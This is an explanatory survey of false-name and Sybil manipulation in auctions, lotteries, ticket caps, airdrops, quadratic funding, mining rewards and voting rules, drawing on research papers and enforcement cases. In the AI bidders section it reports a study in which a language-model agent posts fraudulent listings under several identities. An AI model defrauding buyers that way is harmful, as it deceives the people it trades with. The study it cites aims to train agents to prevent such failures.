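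Suppose Hana bids $100 for items A and B together, Kim bids $99 for A, and Leo bids $49 for B. The highest possible total of winning bids is $148, from selling to Kim and Leo. If a rule sells to them, Leo pays at most $49, and he would pay no more if he had bid $99. Kim's and Leo's bids would then be symmetric, so Kim would also pay at most $49. Without Leo, Kim loses to Hana, but she could enter as both Kim and Leo with two $99 bids, pay at most $98 for both items and keep A, which is worth $99 to her. To prevent this, the rule must sell the pair to Hana when all three bid, which gives a total of $100. Each additional item brings another bidder like Leo, so Hana's $100 becomes a smaller share of the highest possible total.

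| Rule or limit | Share guaranteed with m items | 2 items | 9 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 1/m | 50% | 11% |
| Minimal Bundle, if each bidder wants one bundle | 1/m | 50% | 11% |
| Minimal Bundle, otherwise | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive reserve price, if each bidder wants one bundle | 2/(m + 1) | 67% | 20% |
| Upper limit for false-name-proof rules | 2/(m + 1) | 67% | 20% |
| Upper limit if the rule must also resist withdrawal | 1/m | 50% | 11% |

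Iwasaki and colleagues designed the adaptive reserve price mechanism to reach the limit. It sells two items separately only if the second-best single-item bid is more than half the best bid for all the items (the bundle bid). Each of the two winners then pays at least half of that bundle bid. If someone offers $5 for a pair and two others offer $4 and $3 for one item each, VCG would charge the two small bidders $2 and $1, while this mechanism charges them $2.50 each. One person posing as both would pay $5, the same as under one name. The drawback is that the auctioneer never sells to more than two people.

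Guo and Conitzer found that rules that also resist withdrawal can guarantee at most 1/m. The Set mechanism, which sells all the items as a single lot, guarantees 1/m, so an auctioneer worried about abandoned accounts can't do better in the worst case. Other rules may do better in typical auctions.

### The case for keeping VCG

Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta argue that an auctioneer might do better to tolerate false names than to resist them when complementarity is limited. They call a bidder's values α near-submodular if adding an item to a larger bundle is worth at most α times as much as adding it to a smaller one. They prove that VCG then achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the best total value in any equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing bids. This share doesn't shrink as the number of items grows.

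In one example, a company called Dodgers values each of two broadband licences at $1 billion and the pair at $8 billion. The second licence adds $7 billion, so α is 7 and the guaranteed share is one eighth. Its rival Horizon values one licence or both at $4 billion. Horizon enters as two companies, each bidding $8 billion for a different licence, and wins both for $2 billion. The total value falls from $8 billion to $4 billion, half the maximum and well above the guaranteed eighth. With m items, the known false-name-proof rules can fall to 1/m of the maximum even when values add up. With α = 7, VCG therefore has the better guarantee when there are more than eight items.

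One version of the guarantee allows everyone to use false names, but assumes that no bidder's accounts together bid more than the items are worth to that bidder. Horizon's accounts exceeded that limit by $12 billion. The other version allows such overbidding, but only by one manipulator. Neither version helps with Alice and Bob, because a single item is worthless to them and α is therefore infinite. The guarantee also covers efficiency but not revenue. Horizon's manipulation cut the seller's income from $4 billion to $2 billion. Such a loss matters less to a government that wants licences to go to the bidders who value them most than to a company selling its stock.

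A second argument for VCG is that splitting a bid is risky when the manipulator doesn't know what the others want. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2019), in *VCG Under False-name Attacks*, study two identical items and bidders who each want either one item or the pair. Suppose Bob now values the pair at $100. If a rival offers $80 for the pair, Bob pays $80 under one name and $60 if he splits his bid into two $50 bids under different names. If a rival offers $40 for one item, Bob pays $40 under one name and $80 if he splits, because each account pays separately for keeping the rival out.

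With two bidders, honest bidding under one name is an equilibrium if the chance that a bidder wants only one item is at least two thirds, however the values are distributed. With three or more bidders, no such threshold works for every distribution. For some common distributions, the computed thresholds are well below 100%, but they rise with the number of bidders, so more competition makes honest bidding harder to sustain. These results also depend on bidders not knowing what their rivals want. A bidder who can find out may again profit from using false names.

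### Suppliers, exchanges and referrals

False names can also raise the price a seller receives. Suppose a buyer needs a parcel carried from one city to another. Xavier can do it for $10, and the only alternative costs $20. Under VCG, the buyer hires Xavier and pays him $20. If Xavier poses as two carriers, each covering half the route for $5, the buyer owes each of them $15, which is the $20 alternative minus the $5 bid for the other half. Xavier collects $30 for the same work. If he split the route equally among ten names, each bidding $1, he would collect $110.

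*False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) prevents this by doubling the cost of a team for every member after the first. Xavier's two halves then count as $20 in total and earn him at most $10. The rule also penalizes teams of separate suppliers. In the worst case the buyer overpays by a factor that grows like 2ⁿ, where n is the number of suppliers, and the paper proves that no false-name-proof rule does substantially better. Anyone who hires a chain of AI agents from strangers has the same problem, since the bids don't show whether three agents have one owner.

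In a *combinatorial exchange*, participants trade bundles with one another at prices that balance supply and demand. Nag studies an exchange without money in which each identity receives a small random addition to its budget. The exchange guarantees a form of fairness between identities, but Nag shows that this guarantee does not extend to the principals behind them. If one principal's share of the identities approaches 100%, balancing prices cease to exist. As a remedy, Nag calculates a cost per identity that would outweigh both the gain from lying under one identity and the gain from using many to move prices.

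In a *diffusion auction*, buyers invite their contacts from a social network, and the seller rewards invitations that lead to a sale. Buyers may therefore insert fake accounts, or Sybils, between themselves and their contacts to collect more rewards. Earlier work showed that any deterministic auction that resists Sybils and never loses the seller money can have arbitrarily low total value and revenue.

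Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions*, avoid this limit with a lottery. In the basic version, buyers form a chain and bid between 0 and 1. Each buyer after the first wins with a probability equal to the amount by which her bid exceeds the highest bid before her. If she wins, she pays the first buyer the average of those two bids. A buyer who bids 1 when the highest bid before her is 0.4 has a 60% chance of winning. If she places a fake account ahead of her that bids 0.7, each account has a 30% chance and her total expected payment is the same, so she gains nothing.

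With four buyers who value the item at 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the expected value of the result is 0.72, compared with 0.2 under earlier rules that often give the item to the first buyer. The seller earns nothing in the basic version, but an extended version for general networks also guarantees some revenue.

### The seller's own bidders

False-name-proofness protects the seller from buyers' false bids, but the seller can still place false bids. If Alice has bid $100 in a second-price auction and the next-highest bid is $80, a seller who places a false bid of $95 collects $95 instead of $80. The fake bidder is called a *shill*. A shill bid above $100 would leave the item unsold, so the seller has to guess well or know the bids.

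Three eBay sellers faced charges in 2001 over shill bids they had placed in 1,100 art auctions from more than 40 fake accounts, according to *Scraping and Preprocessing Commercial Auction Data for Fraud Classification* (2018). *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng, 2025) cites an estimate that about 9% of bidders in a sample of eBay Motors auctions were shills and that 22% of listings contained shill bids. In traditional auction houses, auctioneers sometimes announce bids that nobody has made, a practice called "chandelier bidding". New York City allowed this only below the seller's secret minimum price until it repealed the restriction in 2022.

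*Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) explains that a shill bid differs from an openly set minimum price in what the seller knows when he places it. Suppose he has already set the minimum price that maximises his expected revenue. In an ascending auction, under standard assumptions about how bidders' values are distributed, seeing that some people are still bidding gives him no reason to raise that price, so shill bids don't increase his revenue on average. They do increase it if he knows exactly what each bidder would pay.

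One format withstands even a seller with full knowledge. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it, so a shill bid ends the auction and leaves the seller with the item. Komo and colleagues prove that, among single-item auctions in which everyone sees every move, the Dutch auction with a suitable minimum price is the only one that both maximises revenue and has this protection. Its cost is that honesty is no longer the best strategy, because buyers gain by waiting for a lower price. They also prove that a revenue-maximising auction can have at most two of three desirable properties:

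| Auction with a suitable minimum price | Takes one round | Honest bidding is best | Shill bids don't pay on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Sealed first-price | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

This analysis assumes a fixed number of bidders. Zeng lets bidders and sellers create identities for free, and then the seller can profit from shills that never place a serious bid. In a first-price auction, people bid more when they see more rivals, and the number of bidders is as easy to inflate as Moltbook's count of agents. Suppose Alice values an item at $80 and believes that each rival's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If the site shows two bidders, her best bid is $40. If it shows ten, her best bid is $72, even if eight of them belong to the seller.

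Zeng proposes a sealed first-price auction with a suitable minimum price and a hidden number of bidders. This auction maximises revenue, gives the seller no reason to add shills even if he knows the buyers' values, and gives buyers no reason on average to add names. It is essentially the only such auction that also never leaves a bidder worse off. If the site must show the number, the seller's best safe choice is a fixed price, which gives up the extra revenue from competition. When the number is hidden, buyers still have to guess how much to shade their bids and trust the site not to reveal the number secretly to favoured bidders.

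### AI bidders

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have let AI bidders use several names in an auction. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) comes close in method. It tests three language models in single-item auctions, including the sealed second-price auction, and varies how the instructions explain the rules. Each model receives one fixed identity and a list of its opponents, so it cannot bid under a second name.

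*Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies Sybils run by AI, but in a marketplace. A single language-model agent posts fraudulent listings under several identities, wording each one differently, and the project uses reinforcement learning to train agents to prevent such failures. This is evidence about fraud by sellers, and it doesn't show whether an AI bidder told to get two items cheaply would discover Bob's trick. A direct test would let AI bidders register as many accounts as they liked, auction the same items under VCG and under the Minimal Bundle mechanism, and count how often the bidders split their bids under each mechanism.

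## Sharing by headcount or by money spent

A second-price auction of a single item is safe from false names, but the item always goes to whoever will pay most. Many organisers want to spread goods or money more widely. Concert promoters limit how many tickets each fan can buy, charities match small donations, and governments give grants to students. Under such rules, each identity's share depends on what it puts in, and a short calculation shows whether a person gains by using extra names.

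### The splitting test

Suppose an identity that contributes x units, such as dollars or hours of computing, gets weight g(x), and its share is that weight divided by the total of all weights. A principal with x units can contribute them under one name for a weight of g(x), or split them evenly across k names for a total weight of k · g(x/k). She gets a larger share from whichever option has the larger weight.

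If g grows ever more slowly as x rises, the first units under each name count most, so a principal gains by splitting units across several names. If g grows in proportion to x, splitting changes nothing. If g grows faster than that, large accounts have an advantage, so separate principals gain by merging into one. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) illustrates these cases with square roots, simple proportion and squares. The table shows a principal's share when the principal and a single rival each put in 100 units.

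| Weight of an identity | One name | Four names, 25 units each |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every identity | 50% | 80% |
| Square root of the input | 50% | 67% |
| Proportional to the input | 50% | 50% |
| Square of the input | 50% | 20% |

Under the squares rule, two of three equal principals could raise their combined share from 67% to 80% by merging. The first row shows sharing by headcount, where only entering counts.

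### Lotteries

A lottery with one free entry per name shares by headcount. With 100 entrants, each has a 1% chance of winning. If one of them enters under 99 more names, she holds 100 of 199 entries and her chance rises to about 50%.

The first extra name raises her chance from 1% to 1.98%, so it is worth buying if the cost ratio c is below about 0.0098. Each later name adds less. For a $1,000 prize and names at $0.10 each, the price of a British phone verification, she would do best to buy 895 extra names for $89.50. Her chance would be 90% if nobody else did the same.

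### Ticket caps and the BOTS Act

Promoters often price tickets below what some people would pay, so that fans with less money have a chance. Brokers can then profit by buying tickets and reselling them, and sellers try to prevent this with a cap, such as six tickets per buyer. Ordering more gets an account more tickets only up to the cap, so anyone who wants more than six benefits from splitting the order across several accounts.

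The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, makes it illegal to circumvent "a security measure, access control system, or other technological control" that enforces a posted ticket limit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought the first cases under the act in January 2021, accusing three brokers of buying more than 150,000 tickets.

In August 2025 the FTC sued a much larger operation, the Maryland broker Key Investment Group, alleging that it bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster for nearly $57 million in just over a year. It resold part of them for about $64 million. For one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit, it allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets, when 46 accounts would have been enough.

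Ticketmaster checked whether purchases came from verifiable accounts with their own credit cards and internet addresses, and sometimes texted a code to the buyer's phone. According to the complaint, the broker used thousands of card numbers, disguised its internet addresses and received the codes on SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards. One principal with enough cards and numbers can pass all these checks.

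Key Investment Group said it had never used bots and that the FTC was stretching a law against malicious software, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. But the ban covers circumvention by any means. That matters in the case of Elite Events, a Georgia broker that settled with the FTC in July 2026, because it allegedly hired hundreds of people, many abroad, to buy tickets through accounts with invented names or the names of employees.

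Elite Events allegedly used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert, where the limit was again six. It paid $50 to $270 per ticket and resold them for $100 to $400. The settlement set penalties of more than $10.7 million, but the FTC will collect only $300,000 unless the defendants lied about what they could afford. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026) reports that they neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

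The largest case so far began on 15 October 2026, when the US Justice Department sued the California broker REPS & Company. According to *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* (Alston, 2026), the department alleges that REPS spent more than $1.3 billion on tickets to at least 83,000 events and made nearly $121 million by reselling them. That is an average profit of about $6.50 on a $70 ticket.

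The complaint also gives figures for estimating what an extra account was worth. For a Beyoncé concert in 2023, REPS allegedly used at least 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets and made $833,323, or about $640 per account. For a Pitbull concert the following year, it allegedly made about $170 per account. Verifying a US phone number costs $0.26 on average, so even if an account cost a hundred times that, one concert would have more than paid for it. Brokers can also reuse accounts for later concerts.

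A purchase cap also depends on the seller's willingness to enforce it. In September 2025 the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its owner Live Nation, alleging that they advertised strict ticket limits while brokers routinely exceeded them, and then sold the brokers' tickets on Ticketmaster's resale platform. The complaint cites an internal review in which five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for Deceptive Pricing Tactics*. PYMNTS reports that Ticketmaster had flagged brokers with thousands of accounts as early as 2018, but had warned internally that stricter enforcement could seriously hurt it financially.

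### Giveaways and student aid

Cryptocurrency projects often hold airdrops, which give free tokens to early users. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) note in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* that distributing tokens by rules other than simple proportion has led to widespread abuse by people who collect tokens under many identities and then sell them.

Suppose a project gives 100 tokens to every address that has moved at least $10. A user with $1,000 gets 100 tokens if she uses one address and 10,000 if she splits the money across a hundred. She doesn't need the full $1,000, because she can pass the same $10 from one address to the next, paying only the transaction fees. Douceur found the same weakness in networks that test machines at different times.

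LayerZero, a company that connects blockchains, tried to get manipulators to identify themselves before its 2024 airdrop. Anyone who reported their own extra addresses could keep 15% of the tokens those addresses would have received, while anyone who didn't report them and was caught later would get nothing. A principal who cared only about the expected number of tokens would confess only if she thought her chance of being caught was above 85%. LayerZero then published a list of about 800,000 suspected Sybil addresses.

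College aid is also paid per head. In the United States, a college deducts its fees from a student's federal grant and pays the rest to the student. A fake student can collect most of the grant where fees are low, as at California's community colleges. In June 2025, the US Department of Education said it had flagged nearly 150,000 suspect identities in current aid applications. The same month, the Associated Press reported that California's community colleges had counted 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments. At least $11.1 million in aid could not be recovered.

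Many of these applicants used stolen names, so the fraud combines impersonation with false-name manipulation. A student who never hands in work may be dropped before the money arrives, but a language model can now write the coursework. The department responded by requiring some first-time applicants to show a government photo ID in person or on a live video call. This checks applicants' identities but doesn't change the payment rule. Paying aid in proportion to what a student spends would discourage false names, but it would defeat the purpose of the aid.

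### Quadratic voting and quadratic funding

Some rules fall between sharing by headcount and sharing in proportion to spending. In quadratic voting, each voter has a budget of credits, and n votes on one issue cost n² credits. The first vote costs 1 credit and the tenth costs 19, so people buy many votes only on issues they care about a lot. The rule is meant to reflect how strongly people feel without letting big spenders dominate.

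Votes grow with the square root of the credits spent, so splitting credits across several identities yields more votes. One identity with 100 credits can buy 10 votes. Four identities with 25 credits each can buy 5 votes each, or 20 in total, and a hundred identities with one credit each can buy 100. In general, splitting a fixed budget evenly across k identities multiplies the votes by the square root of k. The gain is larger if the organiser gives every new identity its own budget, since four identities with 100 credits each can buy 40 votes, four times as many as one identity.

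Quadratic funding applies the same idea to donations. A sponsor tops up each project's donations so that its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the individual gifts:

match = (√d₁ + √d₂ + … + √dₙ)² − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the gifts from the n donors. If one donor gives $100, the total is 10² = $100 and the match is zero. If a hundred donors give $1 each, the total is 100² = $10,000 and the match is $9,900. The sponsor reasons that a project with a hundred supporters probably benefits more people than a project with one.

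A principal who gives $100 to her own project under 100 names can collect up to $9,900 in matching funds. If she divides a sum D equally among k names, the match is (k − 1)D, so each extra name adds D. At $0.10 per name, the 99 extra names cost $9.90, and she gets her $100 back because the project is hers.

Sponsors usually have a fixed pool, which limits the manipulator's gain but leaves less for other projects. Suppose the pool holds $10,000 and the formula gives all the other projects matches totaling $90,100. The manipulator's $9,900 match brings the total to $100,000, so the sponsor pays 10% of each match. She receives $990, which would otherwise have gone to projects with real supporters.

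Each extra name is so valuable here that a modest price per name will not deter manipulation. Both quadratic rules therefore need evidence that the names belong to different people.

### Sharing in proportion

Bitcoin shares its rewards in proportion to computing power. Its network keeps a public record of payments, and people called miners compete to add each new block of payments by using computers to guess solutions to a puzzle. The first to succeed wins a reward. A miner who makes 5% of all the guesses wins 5% of the time on average, whether she works under one name or a thousand.

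Chen and colleagues showed that if miners care only about their average reward, the proportional rule is the only one that meets five conditions. The rule never charges miners, pays out the whole reward, ignores names and gives no gain from splitting. Miners also can't all gain by pooling their power and sharing the proceeds in proportion to it. Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin*, reached a similar conclusion from three requirements: miners are anonymous, have no reason to consolidate, and have no reason to use fake identities.

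The squares rule resists splitting, but the pooling requirement excludes it because miners would merge until one group controlled the network, which a decentralised system is supposed to prevent. A blockchain could implement the squares rule, because counting near-solutions to the puzzle gives a good estimate of each miner's power. Bitcoin's rule is therefore a choice among workable alternatives.

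If the designer is willing to hold back part of the reward, the fraction paid out can depend on the miners' total computing power, as long as it never falls when that total rises. Each miner's share of the payout must still be proportional to their power.

Real miners also dislike risk. A small miner might wait twenty years on average for a first reward, so miners form pools that share their winnings. Chen and colleagues prove that when miners are risk-averse and one of them wins the whole reward at random, no rule that pays any reward can prevent both splitting and pooling. Dividing each reward among all miners in proportion to their power removes the problem, because the system itself then shares rewards as a pool would.

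Other blockchains use proof of stake, in which a participant's chance of adding a block is proportional to the coins they have deposited. Someone who divides 1,000 coins among a hundred accounts has the same combined chance as before, which is a thousand times that of somebody with one coin. Sharing by money removes the gain from extra names because names no longer affect the shares, but for the same reason the organiser can no longer give small participants any advantage.

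Proportional sharing favours the rich less when shares depend on something other than money. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies contests in which anyone, including an AI agent, can submit an improved solution to a shared problem, such as making a program run faster. Each accepted improvement becomes the public starting point for the next. In one example, Carol raises the best score from 0 to 4, and Alice then raises it from 4 to 14 in two steps of 5. With prizes of $600 and $400 for the top two solvers, Alice gets $600 if she uses one name. If she submits each step under a different name, she gets both prizes and Carol gets nothing.

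Zanolini and Le instead recommend paying for each step according to the progress it adds, on a price scale fixed in advance. At $100 per point, Alice earns $1,000 and Carol $400, no matter how many names Alice uses or how finely she divides her steps. Someone who copies Alice's work and adds 0.01 points earns $1. Among rules that base payment only on a step's starting and finishing scores, only rules of this kind remove the gain from both splitting and merging steps.

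In a replay of part of a real contest under its published prize schedule, the winner of one two-week period would have collected $9,600 instead of $6,000 by using two identities. There is no evidence that anybody did this.

Paying for progress requires measuring it reliably. When scores vary from run to run, a useless change sometimes looks like an improvement. In one test with a small language model, a change that only renamed a variable passed a single comparison in 8 of 20 attempts. Zanolini and Le propose charging a fee for each submission, at least as large as the average amount an attempt earns through luck, and basing payment on fresh runs. Even then, the sponsor's prize fund ended below zero in 35% to 42% of their simulated contests.

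### Measuring inequality when accounts can split

If money-weighted systems favour the rich, their designers will want to know how unequal the shares are. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The figure of 0.88 that commentators have cited for Bitcoin measures inequality between accounts. Nobody knows how many people hold those accounts, so the figure does not prove their claim that Bitcoin is more unequal than any country.

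Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) show in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* that splitting holdings across accounts can make a system look either more or less equal, so measured inequality is not a lower bound on the true figure. If two people have 10 coins each, the Gini coefficient is 0. If one of them moves a single coin to a second account, the accounts hold 10, 9 and 1, and the coefficient rises to 0.3. If one person has 90 coins and another has 10, the coefficient is 0.4, but it falls to 0 if the first spreads her coins equally over nine accounts.

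A better formula can't solve this. Most measures of inequality satisfy the transfer principle, under which moving money from a richer person to a poorer one, without reversing their order, must lower the measure. Suppose one person owns everything and holds it in two accounts. Applied to accounts, the principle requires a 90–10 split to score as more unequal than a 50–50 split, although the same person owns everything in both cases.

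Yaish and colleagues prove that a measure unaffected by splitting can depend only on total wealth, so it gives the same result whether everyone has an equal share or one person owns everything. To measure inequality among principals, an analyst needs outside information about who owns which accounts.

### Why only the second-price auction survives

Pan and colleagues asked whether any rule could spread an item more widely than an auction without rewarding extra names. They considered a single item, or one unit of something divisible, and bidders who each know privately what it is worth to them. For any number of bidders, a rule sets each one's chance of winning and payment. They imposed five conditions:

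- Payment normalisation: a bidder who reports a value of zero pays nothing.
- Non-wastefulness: the whole item always goes to the bidders.
- Symmetry: the outcome depends on the bids and not on who made them.
- Incentive compatibility: the rule is strategy-proof.
- Sybil-proofness: a bidder who reports her true value never gains by adding one more account, whatever that account bids.

Only the second-price auction, with ties broken at random, satisfies all five conditions. The last is weaker than false-name-proofness because it rules out only manipulation that adds one extra account to an honest bid. Replacing it with a stronger version therefore cannot admit any other auction.

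The proof starts from a standard fact about strategy-proof rules. If a bidder who bids z wins with probability x(z), and her true value is v, then her expected gain is the area under x between 0 and v.

1. Alice values the item at $100 and n others bid $60. If Alice's chance of winning is x, the $60 bidders share the remaining chance, 1 − x, equally. Alice could have created one of them herself. That account would win with probability (1 − x)/n and pay at most $60, for a gain of at least $40 each time. To remove the temptation, the arrival of each new $60 bidder must lower Alice's expected gain by at least $40 × (1 − x)/n.
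2. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, but Alice's gain was at most $100 to begin with. So 1 − x can't stay above any fixed amount as the crowd grows, and in some large crowds of $60 bidders Alice is almost certain to win. The same holds for any bid slightly above $60, so her gain in such a crowd is at least about $40. It can only be larger with fewer bidders, so against one $60 bidder she also gains at least $40.
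3. Now suppose that Alice has a single rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Because one of the two always wins and the rule treats them alike, Alice's average gain must be exactly $50. By step 2 she gains at least $100 minus the rival's bid, which also averages $50. She therefore gains exactly that difference, as in a second-price auction, and the higher bidder always wins.
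4. The result extends to larger groups by adding one bidder at a time. If a third bidder's arrival gave a lower bidder some chance of winning, the lower bidder could create that third bidder as a Sybil.

The revelation principle extends the limit to rules with several rounds or other kinds of bids, as long as each participant has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. A promoter who sells cheap tickets by lottery without checking names must therefore give up one of the five conditions.

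### Ways out

Proportional sharing is not incentive compatible. In a raffle with $1 tickets, ten names with one ticket each have the same chance as one name with ten, but the best number of tickets to buy depends on how many others buy. Alice, who values the prize at $100, should buy 25 tickets if the others hold 25 in total, and 16 if they hold 64. She has to guess how many they will hold, and people with more money or a higher value for the prize will still buy more tickets.

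A designer can also withhold some of the prize. A second-price auction with a fixed minimum price does this, because the item stays unsold when all bids are too low. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna divide a prize in a related way, with the total shrinking as more names appear. Suppose each of n names receives an equal amount t(n). A participant who adds a second name gets 2t(n + 1) instead of t(n), so she gains nothing only if each new name cuts the amount per name by at least half. With ten honest participants, each would then receive at most 1/512 of what a lone participant would get, and all ten together at most about 2%. Pan and colleagues give a bidding rule with the same drawback. With ten bidders, it gives out the item with a probability of only about 0.1%.

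The theorem also fails when no buyer wants more than one of several identical items. Pan and colleagues describe a rule for m items that holds a lottery among the m + 1 highest bidders if the lowest of their bids is at least 1/m of the highest. With ten tickets, a top bid of $200 and an eleventh-highest bid of $80, each of the eleven bidders has a 10/11 chance of a ticket. A second account adds little to a chance that is already 91%, and it has to pay too. But only one of the eleven misses out, so the rule spreads tickets only slightly more widely than an auction. It also assumes that nobody wants a second ticket, which excludes the brokers that caps are meant to stop.

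The most useful exception relaxes Sybil-proofness, the requirement that using an extra name never benefits a bidder. Pan and colleagues require only that it not benefit a bidder on average when everyone else bids honestly under one name. In this Bayesian version, bidders know how likely different values are but not their rivals' actual values. A lottery can meet this weaker requirement if its price rises with the number of names.

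In an example with ten bidders, each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If at least two people bid $90 or more, one of them wins at random and pays $90. Otherwise, the rule is a second-price auction. The lottery takes place about 26% of the time.

If Alice values the item at $95, her expected gain under one name is about $6.74. A second name would raise the lottery price to $90.91, so if both her names bid above that price, she would gain at most $4.09, even if she were certain to win. Bidders also do at least as well on average as in an ordinary second-price auction.

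The guarantee depends on a good estimate of how bidders' values are distributed, and on the assumption that the other bidders are real. A broker with 1,300 accounts would push the price up for everyone else. Most ticket sellers deal with buyers for whom each name costs a small fixed amount, and Pan and colleagues leave open how much wider the choice of rules would be in that case.

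## Voting when one actor can cast many votes

An auction can make extra names expensive, because the bidder must pay for whatever each name wins. Most votes have no prices, so a person who casts ten ballots pays only for the names. Each ballot counts the same, and the result applies to everybody.

Majority rule fails when one actor can cast many votes. Suppose 100 members of a forum vote on whether to allow advertising, and 60 of them vote no. An advertiser who adds 21 accounts to the yes side wins by 61 to 60. At $0.10 each, British phone numbers for those accounts cost $2.10. An opponent can reverse the result with two more accounts, and the advertiser can then reverse it again, so the outcome depends mostly on who keeps buying accounts for longer.

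Even a non-binding vote can be worth manipulating. *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences* (Fioravanti and Massó, 2024) gives the example of an anonymous poll on a popular news site, which can put a government under heavy pressure.

When a vote is tied, one more ballot raises a voter's chance of winning from one half to certainty, so it is worth half of what the outcome is worth to her. Majority rule therefore resists extra names only if the cost ratio c, the price of a name divided by the value of the outcome, is at least 1/2. For an outcome worth $1,000, a name would have to cost at least $500.

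### What survives when names are free

Conitzer identified which voting rules remain possible when anyone can create extra identities for free. He considered rules that depend only on the ballots and may use chance. The rules also had to be *neutral*, meaning that they treat all options alike, satisfy participation, and be false-name-proof even when a voter's extra ballots differ from the first.

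All such rules have the same form. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random and ignores the ballots. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every ballot ranks the same one higher, that option wins. If the ballots disagree at all, the rule flips a fair coin to choose between the two.

With two options, A and B, let P(a, b) be the chance that A wins when there are a ballots for A and b ballots for B.

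1. Participation means that another ballot for A never lowers P. False-name-proofness means that it never raises P once A has a ballot, since the person who cast that ballot could add the next one herself. Further ballots for A therefore change nothing.
2. The same holds for B, so P(100, 1) equals P(1, 1), and so does every other count in which both options have support.
3. Neutrality requires P(1, 1) to be 1/2.

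A vote of 100 to 1 therefore goes to a coin toss, and the rule can follow the voters only when they are unanimous.

With more than two options, even a unanimous favourite can lose. Suppose every voter ranks A first, B second and C third, and the rule always draws a pair at random. A wins if the pair includes it, which happens two times out of three. Otherwise B wins, although everybody prefers A. With ten options, the unanimous favourite is in the pair only 20% of the time. In the three-option case, if one voter out of 100 submits the reverse ranking, the ballots disagree about every pair and each option wins a third of the time.

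A voting rule that isn't neutral between the alternatives can be false-name-proof without a coin flip, but it still needs unanimity. One such rule keeps the current policy unless every ballot supports a change, so a single objector can block any change.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti considered a weaker requirement, that a rule resist only exact copies of a ballot. They proved that no deterministic rule can meet it while also satisfying participation and neutrality.

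In the argument, Ana has voted and a second voter with the same ranking then joins. The result must not improve for Ana, or she could gain by creating the second voter herself. It must not get worse for the second voter, who would otherwise be worse off for joining. Because the two share a ranking, the result must stay the same. The rule can therefore depend on which rankings are submitted, but not on how many people submit each one.

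Suppose that every possible ranking appears once. If the winner and another option swap names, the set of rankings is unchanged, so the winner must stay the same. But under a neutral rule, the other option must now win, so no single option can be the winner.

Rules that count each distinct ballot only once resist copying, and they can respond to voters in richer ways if the designer gives up full neutrality. For choosing a set of items, one such rule selects each item that appears on more than half of the distinct ballots. Suppose one voter wants only item Y, another wants only Z, and Ana wants only X. Each item is on one ballot out of three, so the rule selects nothing. Ana can then add one ballot for X and Y and another for X and Z. X is now on three of the five distinct ballots, while Y and Z are on two each, so the rule selects only X. Repeating her first ballot would have achieved nothing,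 but an AI agent can vary its ballots as easily as it can repeat them, so a site open to agents needs protection against varied ballots as well as copies.

### Separate items and options on a line

Conitzer's theorem allows voters to have any ranking at all. Better rules exist where a voter's preferences follow a known pattern.

One such pattern arises when a group chooses any number of items from a list, such as which features to switch on in shared software. A voter's preferences are *separable* if adding a given item always improves the result for her or always makes it worse, whatever else the group selects.

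Fioravanti and Massó proved that any rule that is strategy-proof, resists repeat voting and can produce every possible set of items must decide each item separately. For each item, the rule requires either just one vote or a vote from everybody. These rules also resist extra ballots that differ from the first.

Any requirement between a single supporting vote and unanimity gives someone a reason to vote under extra names. If a feature needs two votes to pass, its only supporter can cast the second under another name. If it takes two objections to block the feature, a lone objector can do the same.

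The one-vote rule suits decisions where an unwanted item does little harm, such as adding topics to an agenda. Unanimity suits decisions where a mistake is serious, such as releasing members' private data. But false-name-proofness means only that nobody gains by voting under several names instead of one. It does not settle who should have a vote, so an outsider with a single account can still impose an item under the one-vote rule or veto one under unanimity.

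This exception fails when a voter's opinion of one item depends on which others are chosen. Bonifacio and Fioravanti use an example from earlier work, in which a professor on a hiring committee would welcome either of two candidates but expects chaos if the department hires both. Suppose one vote is enough to hire a candidate, and the first candidate already has one. If the professor votes for the second, her favourite, the department hires both, so she does better by not voting. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if voters may have any preferences over sets of items, no rule can satisfy five conditions together: voters gain nothing by voting repeatedly, voters never do better by abstaining, items are treated equally, any set of items can win, and ballots list only a voter's favourite set. The five are compatible if preferences are separable.

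When the options lie on a line, such as possible membership fees, and each voter prefers options closer to her favourite, choosing the median (the middle vote) is strategy-proof if each voter casts one ballot. If three voters want fees of $10, $20 and $60, the fee is $20. But the third voter can add two accounts that also vote for $60, which raises the median to $60.

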